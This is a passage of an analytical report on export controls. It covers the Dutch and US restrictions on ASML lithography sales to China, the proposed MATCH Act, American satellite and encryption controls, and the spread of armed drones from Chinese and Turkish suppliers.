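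The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly *k* × λ / NA. Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and *k* depends on the factory's process and can't fall below 0.25. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. If *k* is 0.3, these "immersion" machines print features of about 43 nanometres. At the same *k*, extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print features of about 12 nanometres because they use 13.5-nanometre light, even though the standard model's NA is only 0.33.

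A factory without EUV can still make finer patterns by splitting a layer into several exposures, a method called multiple patterning. Each extra exposure takes machine time and can be misaligned, so chips cost more to make and a larger share of them fail. The EU and American rules therefore set thresholds for alignment as well as feature size.

Only ASML makes EUV machines. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. It produces the light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second. ASML and its suppliers needed about two decades to make this reliable, and its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, supply the mirrors and the lasers, and a Californian firm that ASML bought in 2013 supplies the light source. An EUV machine weighed 180 tons and cost about USD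 150 million in 2020, according to *Export controls and the US-China tech war* by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China.

ASML sold 279 DUV machines and 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). It has some competition in DUV, the older technology. Nikon also makes immersion machines, though ASML sells the large majority, and both Nikon and Canon make simpler machines for less demanding layers. The main Chinese lithography company, SMEE in Shanghai, has mostly sold machines for much older generations of chips.

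### How the controls grew

In 2018 China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, ordered an EUV machine from ASML. The Wassenaar Arrangement already listed the technology, so ASML needed a licence to export it. According to MERICS, Washington put intense pressure on the Dutch government to block the sale, and the government did not grant the licence. In January 2020 the Chinese ambassador complained that the Dutch were "politicizing our trade relationship under American pressure". The Netherlands was formally applying an ordinary multilateral control, but its decision alone determined whether SMIC could buy a machine, because no other country had one to sell.

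DUV machines were harder to restrict because China was already buying them in large numbers and the control lists did not cover most of them. The Netherlands added restrictions in stages, alongside the United States and Japan.

| In effect from | Control |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands withholds the EUV licence |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts its own chip-making equipment for advanced Chinese factories |
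| July 2023 | Japan requires licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment |
| September 2023 | The Dutch national list of June 2023 covers the newer immersion machines |
| November 2023 | The United States claims control over some older immersion machines bound for advanced Chinese factories |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| April 2025 | The Netherlands adds some measuring and inspection equipment |
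| November 2025 | The EU list covers the newer immersion machines |

The controls on older immersion machines are an example of American pressure. The original Dutch rule did not cover these machines because they align layers less precisely than its 1.5-nanometre limit, but Washington claimed authority over them because they contained American parts. When the Netherlands adopted its own licence requirement a year later, ASML could apply to The Hague instead. The Dutch government regained the power to decide on these exports by agreeing to restrict them. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, describes a relationship that has "mostly bent to US pressure".

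The Dutch case is weak evidence that other states follow when a European country imposes controls first. The Netherlands and Japan both followed the United States, at about the same time.

### ASML's sales to China

ASML's Chinese sales more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to its annual reports. If the controls had hurt the company in the simple way that critics predict, those sales should have fallen after 2023.

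| Year | Sales to China (EUR billion) | Total sales (EUR billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.7 | 18.6 | 15% |
| 2022 | 2.9 | 21.2 | 14% |
| 2023 | 7.3 | 27.6 | 26% |
| 2024 | 10.2 | 28.3 | 36% |

China's share then declined to about a third of machine sales in 2025, and ASML expects China to account for about 20% of total sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That would still be about EUR 6.5 billion if total sales match the EUR 32.7 billion of 2025, more than twice what ASML sold to China in 2022.

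Stockpiling explains part of the surge. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, the rules took effect in September, and licences allowed some deliveries until the end of the year, so Chinese buyers had up to ten months to bring purchases forward. If sales to China had stayed at their 2022 level, ASML would have sold EUR 11.6 billion less there in 2023 and 2024. But ASML also had a large backlog of Chinese orders from the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, which it could fill when customers elsewhere postponed deliveries. China was also building many factories for ordinary chips, which the controls did not target. The annual totals don't show how much each cause contributed.

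Another reason ASML lost so little is that a Chinese factory that could not buy a newer immersion machine could often buy a slightly older one from ASML. ASML therefore replaced part of the refused sale with its own permitted products, whereas in the earlier model other suppliers replaced it. This protected Dutch revenue but meant that the controls prevented less, which helps explain why Washington kept pressing for wider ones.

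The cost of the EUV refusal is harder to see, because the lost sales never appeared in ASML's accounts. SMIC ordered one machine, and more orders would surely have followed. For much of the period, though, ASML could not build EUV machines fast enough for its customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so it could usually sell a machine elsewhere if it could not send it to Shanghai.

### What Chinese factories made without the machines

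In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made in a 7-nanometre process, according to the analysis firm TechInsights. (Such names refer to a generation of technology and no longer to the size of anything on the chip.) SMIC used DUV machines and multiple patterning to make the processor. In December 2025 TechInsights identified another SMIC process in a different Huawei phone. It fitted more transistors into the same area than the 7-nanometre process, but fewer than the 5-nanometre process that TSMC of Taiwan, the world's leading contract chipmaker, had been using for mass production since 2020.

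The controls account for only part of this lag of more than five years, because SMIC was already behind. It began mass production of 14-nanometre chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started making a comparable generation. By this crude measure, the lag has grown by a year or two since the Netherlands withheld the EUV licence, and American restrictions on SMIC are partly responsible for that increase.

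The controls probably raised China's costs and reduced its output more than they delayed its first advanced chip. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for 7- and 5-nanometre production, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, was less than a third of TSMC's. At those prices a fixed budget buys about 30% less. The Chinese government can subsidise the difference, but SMIC still needs many more machines to make the same number of working chips, which limits how far it can expand production even with plenty of money.

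### What Chinese toolmakers have built

Chinese companies are trying to make both kinds of machine. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. A machine that is still being tested is not yet ready for production, where it has to process thousands of wafers a day with very few errors.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

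Chinese demand for ASML's machines provides more recent evidence. Zhang reports that in October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, described this demand as still strong and expected the construction of new factories to support it in 2027 and beyond. Chinese chipmakers have strong political reasons to buy domestic machines. If they still plan to spend billions on the machines ASML is allowed to sell them, domestic ones are probably not yet good enough or plentiful enough, even in the older kinds.

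### Delay and the push for self-reliance

Critics argue that such controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. On the same day in October, ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that tighter American rules would speed up China's development of rival technology. Dassen speaks for a company that wants to keep selling, but his argument is plausible. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk production on an untried local machine. Once it can't, the local toolmaker gains a customer and the factory experience it needs to improve.

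Not all of the Chinese investment is a response to the controls, however. SMEE was founded in 2002, and the state was funding lithography research well before 2019. China set up its first large national chip fund in 2014 and a third, worth 344 billion yuan (about USD 47 billion), in May 2024. The controls probably made the later spending larger and more urgent, but nobody can know how much China would have spent without them.

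Without the refusal, SMIC could have had an EUV machine by about 2020. If Chinese EUV machines start making chips between 2028 and 2030, the refusal will have kept the technology out of Chinese factories for roughly eight to ten years. It delayed the chips themselves by much less, because multiple patterning partly replaced EUV. The restrictions on immersion machines came after China had bought large numbers of them, and still allowed ASML to sell many more. They therefore caused a shorter delay and a smaller loss to ASML, but gave China much the same incentive to replace foreign suppliers.

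The Dutch record therefore supports early control of a machine that only one company can make. It gives much less support to piecemeal restrictions with long notice periods. Critics are right that refusing exports encourages substitutes, but the substitute for EUV machines has taken a long time to arrive.

### The MATCH Act

The United States now wants its allies to go much further. On 2 April 2026 Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and ten colleagues from both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), or MATCH Act. As introduced, the bill would give American officials 60 days to list the machines and factories it covers and require them to start negotiating with allied supplier countries at once. By day 150 they would either certify to Congress that every such country had adopted matching controls or name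 those that had not. They could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, for allies already taking concrete steps.

For any country on that list, the United States would impose the controls itself. It could claim jurisdiction over the finished machines or forbid the use of American components in machines bound for China. ASML's machines use an American light source, which makes this a serious threat. Washington could lift the American controls if the ally later adopted its own. The Act would expire after five years.

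The original bill would have covered all immersion machines whatever their alignment, so the thresholds in the Dutch controls that let ASML sell older models would no longer have mattered. The only general exception was for existing foreign-owned factories in China. The bill would also have banned servicing, including repairs, calibration, software updates and remote advice, at advanced Chinese factories and at those of named companies such as Huawei. Buyers can't stockpile servicing ahead of a ban as they can machines, so a servicing ban could undo part of what China gained from its purchases in 2023 and 2024.

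The bill also contains a version of the foreign availability test. Apart from the items it names, the bill covers equipment only if no "country of concern", meaning China and a few others, makes it in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. The test does not count machines from allied countries, on the assumption that the allies will also refuse to sell them. A slow or less reliable Chinese machine would not count as a substitute either. The test is based on what China can make on the day the Act becomes law, so later Chinese progress would not remove an item from the list.

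The bill advanced quickly at first. Senators from both parties introduced a companion version on 13 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the original on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In July its backers moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chip exports. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, thought the MATCH Act unlikely to pass until November, when allegations that a Singapore company had helped smuggle American AI chips to China strengthened supporters of tighter controls.

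On 8 December Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, was still calling the MATCH Act too broad and suggesting that it might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Later that day a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included the Act. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying Congress had softened the original. The new text would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that suppliers may currently export to China. The House could vote that week, but as of 9 December the Act was not law.

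### The European objections

The Dutch government began lobbying against the bill in June. On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that it went "way too far" and could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage. Stan quotes him as saying "We will not simply be told what to do" and reports that he promised to ask the American administration not to enforce the Act if Congress passed it. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary, given the rules and agreements already in place. On 9 December Sjoerdsma left for two days of talks in Washington.

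Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays reporting by the news site POLITICO. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. After the meeting, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination with Washington on an equal footing.

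Šefčovič also said that the EU's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". This may well be true of smuggled lithography machines, since a machine of that size is hard to hide and needs ASML's engineers to run it. But the American complaint is mainly about sales that Dutch law allows, such as ASML's shipments of older immersion machines to China. The bill is meant to stop these sales, which are not leakage in the commissioner's sense.

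Estimates of ASML's possible losses from the MATCH Act are large but uncertain. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts them at up to USD 9 billion in sales. According to ABC News, the investment research firm Morningstar estimated that EUR 5 to 7 billion in sales was at risk, but added that demand was so strong that ASML could redirect most of it to other customers. Nicole Maes, a Dutch member of parliament, has called the Act "disastrous for ASML", but on Morningstar's view the immediate damage would be much smaller, at least while the AI chip boom lasts. Servicing income would be harder to replace, because the machines are already in China.

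China could also retaliate. Reiners notes that China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths were a response to American measures but also hit European companies. He thinks China might punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if ASML stopped servicing Chinese factories. ASML publicly opposed the MATCH Act in December, warning of knock-on effects across the whole chip industry (Boero, 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*).

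### One argument, used in both directions

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue, as European industry usually does, that acting alone puts domestic firms at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research have lost Chinese customers since 2022, while foreign rivals have kept some of theirs. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, calls this the "allied gap". One of the bill's stated aims is "a level global playing field". According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill's stated goal is to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers, at the expense of American producers.

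Some evidence supports their view. Bonnet and colleagues found that exports of chip-making equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States restricted its own trade with China. DIGITALEUROPE predicted the same kind of displacement in 2018, but with European firms losing business to outsiders, if the EU adopted an EU-only list of surveillance tools.

European governments also appeal to fair competition, but they measure it differently. Supporters of the Act want American and European companies to face the same rules. Sjoerdsma is concerned with what the rules would cost, as is Zeiss, which warned of a "disproportionate burden" on European high-tech firms. No American company makes immersion lithography machines, so a ban on selling them would fall entirely on ASML and Nikon, even if Congress worded it to treat all companies equally.

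The supporters' argument is strongest for etching and deposition tools, where Tokyo Electron of Japan competes directly with American companies and a Chinese factory that can't buy from one may well buy from the other. The argument is much weaker for lithography, because ASML has no American rivals there, although it competes with American firms in some measuring and inspection equipment. The better reason to restrict ASML's immersion machines is that China can't easily replace them. This is a security argument, and it would hold even if no American toolmaker had lost a sale.

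Equal rules for American and European firms would also leave both at a disadvantage to Chinese toolmakers, who would face less competition in China. The bill's original text is evidently meant to address this. It treats the factories of Chinese toolmakers as restricted buyers too, so that companies like SMEE could not get American or allied components for their own machines. If that worked, it would slow the development of the substitutes that Dassen expects the Act to encourage. Success would depend on the suppliers of these components, which are much smaller and easier to smuggle than a lithography machine and come from many more companies.

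The threat changes the choice considerably for the Netherlands. In the earlier payoff table, a state was tempted to sell because it could take the whole contract when its partner refused. Under the Act, Washington would block the sale anyway, so if the Dutch refused to cooperate, they would save little business and lose control over the licences. The original bill required officials to assess incentives for allies but set aside no money for those incentives, although Park argues that the United States must offset what its controls cost its partners. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law. President Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi Jinping and might leave the toughest provisions unused, but a later president could enforce them.

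## American satellite and encryption controls in the 1990s and 2000s

The United States restricted exports of satellites and encryption products more tightly than other suppliers did. Its firms had foreign competitors, unlike ASML, which has no rival in EUV machines. American satellite makers led their market by a wide margin in the 1990s, but European companies could also build communications satellites, and American software firms faced competing encryption products from dozens of countries. Much of the lost business went to European firms, which now fear losing sales in the same way.

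### How satellites became munitions again

The United States has treated commercial satellites as munitions for most of the years since 1976. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which face lighter rules. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. Insurers demanded an explanation before they would cover more Chinese launches, and engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation without a licence. The Cox Report, the product of a congressional inquiry, cited the Defense Department's view that the engineers had very likely led China to the real fault.

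Congress worried that the advice would also improve China's missiles, so it ordered satellites and all their parts back onto the munitions list from 15 March 1999. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, points out that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, which the companies' satellite licences had never covered. The new law's security requirements were also odd. American manufacturers had to pay for guards in Russia to protect a table built to hold a satellite, even after the satellite was gone, but the law did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for an American rocket.

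Every component of a satellite, even a simple bolt, now counted as a munition. Munitions fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), and an arms embargo barred their export to China. The United States also claimed control over foreign satellites that contained American parts, which no other country did for its own parts. A French manufacturer that used one American sensor therefore needed American permission to send the finished satellite to a customer or launch site abroad.

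### Satellites without American parts

The easiest way for satellite makers to avoid American export rules was to stop buying American parts. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review's 2006 essay *The effects of export control on the space industry*. No Chinese operator had bought a satellite under American export rules since 1999, and European and Israeli makers had won more than six Chinese orders.

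American satellite makers also lost friendly customers. In 2003 the Arab satellite operator Arabsat chose the European company Astrium over its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that American licensing would delay delivery. Telesat of Canada also switched to Astrium for one satellite. Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006) reports that some governments set bidding deadlines that no company needing ITAR approval could meet.

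These orders are good evidence of displacement. They don't show how much business the industry lost overall, which several studies tried to measure.

### What the studies found

The most detailed study is the Air Force Research Laboratory and Department of Commerce's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007). The government sent a compulsory survey to 274 space companies and business units and received 202 usable replies. Respondents reported losing USD 2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of ITAR licensing, or about USD 588 million a year. The losses equalled about 1% of the industry's revenue but 17% of its foreign sales, because American space companies sold mostly at home.

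Delays were a larger problem than refusals, which caused few of these losses. The average wait for a technical assistance agreement, which a company needed before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The government refused 67 applications in four years, about 1% of the total.

Complying with the rules cost the industry an average of USD 49 million a year. Compliance costs were about 1% of foreign sales for the large prime contractors but nearly 8% for the smallest suppliers. A sixth of the companies said they had decided not to apply for licences in future.

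The sales figures are estimates by companies that wanted looser rules, but the estimates leave out business that firms never pursued. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents the manufacturers, later put the loss at USD 20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *AIA*. That is about USD 1.9 billion a year, more than three times the survey's figure.

The 2007 study also compared American market shares before and after the change, using three different measures.

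| What the share measures | Before the rule | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from building satellites | 63% (1996–1998) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–1998) | 79% | 65% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, high orbit only | 72% (1994–1998) | 66% | 62% |

The American share fell by 10, 19 or 21 percentage points, depending on the measure. Satellite Today attributes a widely circulated estimate of a steeper fall, from 83% to 50%, to CSIS. Breaking Defense also cites CSIS, but for a fall from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008.

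The high-orbit figure is probably the fairest of the three for judging the export rule, because it excludes the large low-orbit networks, such as Iridium and Globalstar, that American companies built in the late 1990s. Those networks raised the American share of all launches, and that share was likely to fall once they were complete, whatever the export law.

*Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base and the Impact of Export Controls*, a 2008 CSIS briefing by a working group of former officials and industry figures, drew partly on the 2007 survey data, so it is not fully independent confirmation. It mainly examined whether the controls served national security. In *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao*, Chao (2009), one of the group's chairs, told Congress that the controls may have slowed other space powers or raised their costs but had not stopped them. They may even have pushed countries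 that were happy to buy American components to develop their own.

Chao mentions the delay and higher costs only briefly, and neither the survey nor the testimony measures them. The American studies count lost sales much better than they show what the controls prevented.

### Other reasons for the fall in American share

Satellite makers' revenue statistics count a sale in the year of launch, typically two or three years after the order. Customers had therefore ordered many of the satellites launched between 1999 and 2001 before the rule changed, yet the revenue share had already fallen by 11 of the eventual 21 percentage points by then. The 1996 to 1998 baseline has a similar problem, because customers had ordered some of the satellites launched in those years during the earlier period of munitions controls.

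Hoffner puts more weight on the telecommunications slump. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and a third American company, Teledesic, cancelled its planned network. The slump seems to have hurt American manufacturers most, which would have reduced their market share. But it can't easily explain the whole decline. World revenue from building satellites averaged about USD 10 billion a year in both 1996–1998 and 2002–2006, while the American part fell from USD 6.6 billion to USD 4.2 billion and foreign manufacturers' revenue rose by roughly the same amount.

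European industrial policy helped European satellite makers. Governments invested directly in commercial satellite manufacturing, and the French state owned part of Alcatel. European makers introduced three new satellite platforms in the five years before the 2007 survey, while American makers had introduced none since 1999. But some of this policy was a reaction to ITAR. American companies reported in the survey that the European Space Agency was paying to develop replacements for their products, and engineers redesigned one navigation sensor to use French components instead of American ones. No study has separated Europe's reaction to ITAR from what it would have done anyway.

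The best evidence against lasting damage is that the American share of revenue recovered to 69% in 2013, higher than before the rule, while satellites were still on the munitions list. The share might have been higher still under a looser rule, but it should not have recovered this much if the rule had permanently driven customers to Europe. The individual lost orders are still convincing evidence of harm, but the market-share figures can't support the claim that ITAR crippled the industry.

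### The 2012 review and the new rules

The 1999 law took away the President's power to move satellites off the munitions list, and only Congress could restore it. The President could still ease controls on every other dual-use item once it became widely available abroad.

Congress asked the Departments of Defense and State to review satellite export controls. Their *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), known as the Section 1248 report, concluded that keeping commonly available satellites on the munitions list put American manufacturers at a disadvantage with "no noticeable benefit to national security". It recommended moving communications satellites without classified components, and less powerful imaging satellites, to the dual-use list. After thirteen years, the United States was still the only space power that controlled all commercial satellites as munitions.

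According to the review, a country with little experience in space could use these satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming, so the departments still wanted to require licences. They also noted that when a country avoids American parts, the US government learns less about what it is building, a loss that sales figures don't show.

In late 2012 Congress passed a defence bill that gave the President back the power to move satellites off the munitions list, as Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* recounts. President Obama signed it in January 2013, and most commercial satellites came off the list in November 2014. It remained illegal to send satellites to China, including foreign satellites with even a trivial American part.

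### What China gained

China lost access to American satellites and replaced them with European and Israeli ones. It also invested in its own large communications satellite, the DFH-4, which it sold to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review says China marketed the DFH-4 successfully to countries worried about American export policy. For finished satellites, the fraction replaced, *r*, was therefore high.

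China's launch business did worse, at least for a time. China had launched American satellites in the 1990s, but the first ITAR-free satellite flew on a Chinese rocket only in April 2005, six years after the rule changed. Business then grew. China charged the European operator Eutelsat up to 40% less than Western competitors' prices to launch a satellite in 2010, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*.

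American parts were harder to avoid than advertised. State Department investigators found that the best-selling ITAR-free model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled American components all along. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had failed to get licences. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had dropped the ITAR-free line. China had therefore received some American technology that the rule was meant to deny it, but it lost its European source of ITAR-free satellites once the authorities enforced the rule. American components may have been harder to replace than American satellites.

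None of this shows how much the controls held back China's own space programme. Hoffner calls for research on this and notes that China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellite in 2000 regardless of American policy.

### Limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a key, a long number that the recipient needs to read it. An attacker can try every possible key, but each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, finding a 40-bit key would take about three seconds, and finding a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

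The United States restricted encryption exports by key length. Until 1996 it treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the manufacturer submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a feature that would let the authorities obtain a user's key. Americans could buy stronger products at home. But showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American office also counted as an export, according to Denning and Baugh's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (1999).

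The Department of Commerce made a serious case for controlling encryption exports. It argued that a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography, and that new producers were mostly in friendly countries. If that was right, controlling a few American companies would affect most users even though the mathematics was public.

### The survey of foreign encryption products

For *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates tested whether strong encryption products were available outside the United States. They updated a database that went back to 1993 by posting requests in online forums, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. In three weeks they found 149 foreign products that the December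 1997 version had missed or that had appeared since.

The new total was 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167 used strong methods such as Triple DES, whose keys have an effective length of at least 112 bits. The researchers had bought or downloaded many foreign products and judged them comparable to American ones on average.

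Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the study, and Network Associates itself sold encryption. The counts are still useful because anyone could check the named products. But they measure availability, not sales, so a product with a dozen customers counted as much as a web browser with millions. Only about a fifth of the products clearly offered strong encryption. Some of the apparent growth may also reflect better searching.

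Several European companies used the American limits in their advertising. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than exported Netscape or Microsoft browsers had. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, so American competitors were also losing sales of the banking software sold with it. Some American companies responded by buying foreign encryption businesses and keeping the engineers abroad so that they could export from there, which meant that the control shifted development as well as sales out of the United States.

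### Weak encryption in ordinary products

Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the controls futile because strong products were easy to find overseas. This was true for a bank with a security department and probably for a careful criminal, but not necessarily for someone who used whatever encryption came with a browser. Exported versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers were limited to 40-bit encryption, and most people had no reason to look for a foreign add-on and no way to judge one.

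A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency supports this distinction. It found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose programs. So the controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, although nobody has a good estimate of how many. The value of *r* was close to 1 for the buyers who cared most about secrecy and much lower for everyone else.

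This was a real preventive effect for an intelligence agency that wanted to read large amounts of ordinary foreign traffic, but it was close to the opposite of what the government wanted from a policy aimed at terrorists and other careful targets. It also left ordinary users more exposed to criminals. The weakness outlasted the rule. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on old export-grade encryption that their software still supported.

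In January 2000 the United States allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to most private customers after a technical review. Companies could also export widely sold "retail" products to most governments. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned. The new rules were still hard to use because they defined terms such as "retail" at great length and kept reporting requirements, according to FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products Incorporating Encryption Functionality*.

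CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, overstates both the American loss and the lack of effect on opponents when it cites satellites and encryption as cases in which the United States gave up opportunities for a global lead "without affecting opponent capabilities". American satellite makers recovered their market share, and American companies continued to dominate software, while Brokat became insolvent in 2001. The effect on opponents is mostly unmeasured and may not be zero.

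### Why satellites and software differ

A large communications satellite cost USD 200–500 million in the mid-2000s, and five companies, three American and two European, dominated the market. Its maker needs special test facilities, and its owner needs a rocket, insurance and a ground station. Officials can therefore track a satellite, and sometimes its parts, for years. Encryption, by contrast, is software that a competent programmer can write from published methods and anyone can copy for free, like the files of an AI model.

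Alcatel and Astrium could each build a complete satellite and had room for more orders, which was enough to replace most of what American companies refused to sell, even though satellites should have been much easier to control than encryption. The government could not contain encryption technology, but it did have power over the few American companies whose programs came with most people's computers. Encryption controls therefore probably had a large effect on ordinary users, although judging by the number of alternative products, they would have seemed to have none.

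The satellite case also suggests that foreign manufacturers have less reason to design out European components than American ones. Customers avoided American parts largely because the United States claimed authority over the finished product wherever it went. The EU makes no such general claim under its Dual-Use Regulation, so it also has less power over what happens to European components after export.

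## Armed drones: restraint by some suppliers and sales by others

When the United States refused to sell armed drones, China sold them instead, followed by Turkey, which had itself tried and failed to buy them from Washington. In the satellite trade, European firms had filled the gap. Canada later stopped supplying the camera for Turkey's best-selling drone, so the drone trade is also a test of how quickly a buyer can replace a missing component.

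### A missile rule applied to aircraft

The strictest rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime apply to Category I systems, which can travel more than 300 kilometres and carry more than 500 kilograms. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of them. Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, by the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, explains that the regime covers drones because, when it was founded in 1987, most drones flew one-way missions to test missile accuracy or made very short surveillance flights. Modern drones stay up for hours or days and come back, but the American Predator and Reaper still counted as Category I. Between 2011 and 2019 the United States exported armed drones to only one country, France.

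Human rights concerns were an obstacle alongside the regime. Turkey wanted armed drones to fight Kurdish insurgents, and American officials feared human rights violations, as the former State Department official Vann Van Diepen told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Israel, the other early producer, officially restricts sales of drones that can fire missiles. While both countries limited sales, few others could get armed drones. Before 2011, Britain was the only other country that had them.

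### China, then Turkey

China does not belong to the Missile Technology Control Regime. It says that it follows the guidelines anyway and that its export models fall just below Category I. But it attaches fewer conditions to their use than the United States, whose policy from 2015 required buyers to respect international humanitarian and human rights law. In The Wire China's *The Drone Dealer* (2021), the airpower researcher Justin Bronk says that countries wanting armed drones had nowhere to go but China.

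China delivered 220 drones to 16 countries in about a decade, according to SIPRI figures in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. *The Sky’s the Limit* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, puts the number of countries at about 18, with Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as the main customers.

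Turkey is a member of the regime, and its Bayraktar TB2 stays below the Category I limits. ProPublica stresses that operators can control the drone from up to 185 miles (298 kilometres) away, just inside the range limit. The payload matters more, because it would keep the TB2 out of Category I whatever the drone's range. *TB2 Bayraktar* (Péria-Peigne, 2023) puts it at under 100 kilograms.

Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) counted at least 26 states with Turkish drones by December 2023, while Baykar, which makes the TB2, said it had exported armed drones to 33. American companies did not lose all of these sales, because many of the buyers would probably never have bought an American Reaper. A TB2 cost about USD 5 million, against an estimated USD 20 million for a Reaper, and buyers also valued Turkish training and the TB2's record in battle.

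The American refusal was not the only cause of the Turkish industry's growth. Baykar began developing drones in 2000, and in 2004 the Turkish state started offering large defence contracts to private firms. That policy was partly a response to Western arms restrictions going back to Turkey's 1974 intervention in Cyprus.

### Who acquired drones after China began selling

In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) used data from 1994 to 2019 to test how security threats such as terrorism, the desire for status, and whether a country was a democracy affected its likelihood of pursuing or obtaining armed drones. From 1994 to 2010, the type of government made no significant difference. From 2011 to 2019, after China had entered the market, non-democracies were significantly more likely to pursue armed drones and to obtain them.

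The three researchers write in Al Majalla that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of them bought from China. Nine of those 11 were not democracies in the year they first acquired the drones. Overall, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in that period.

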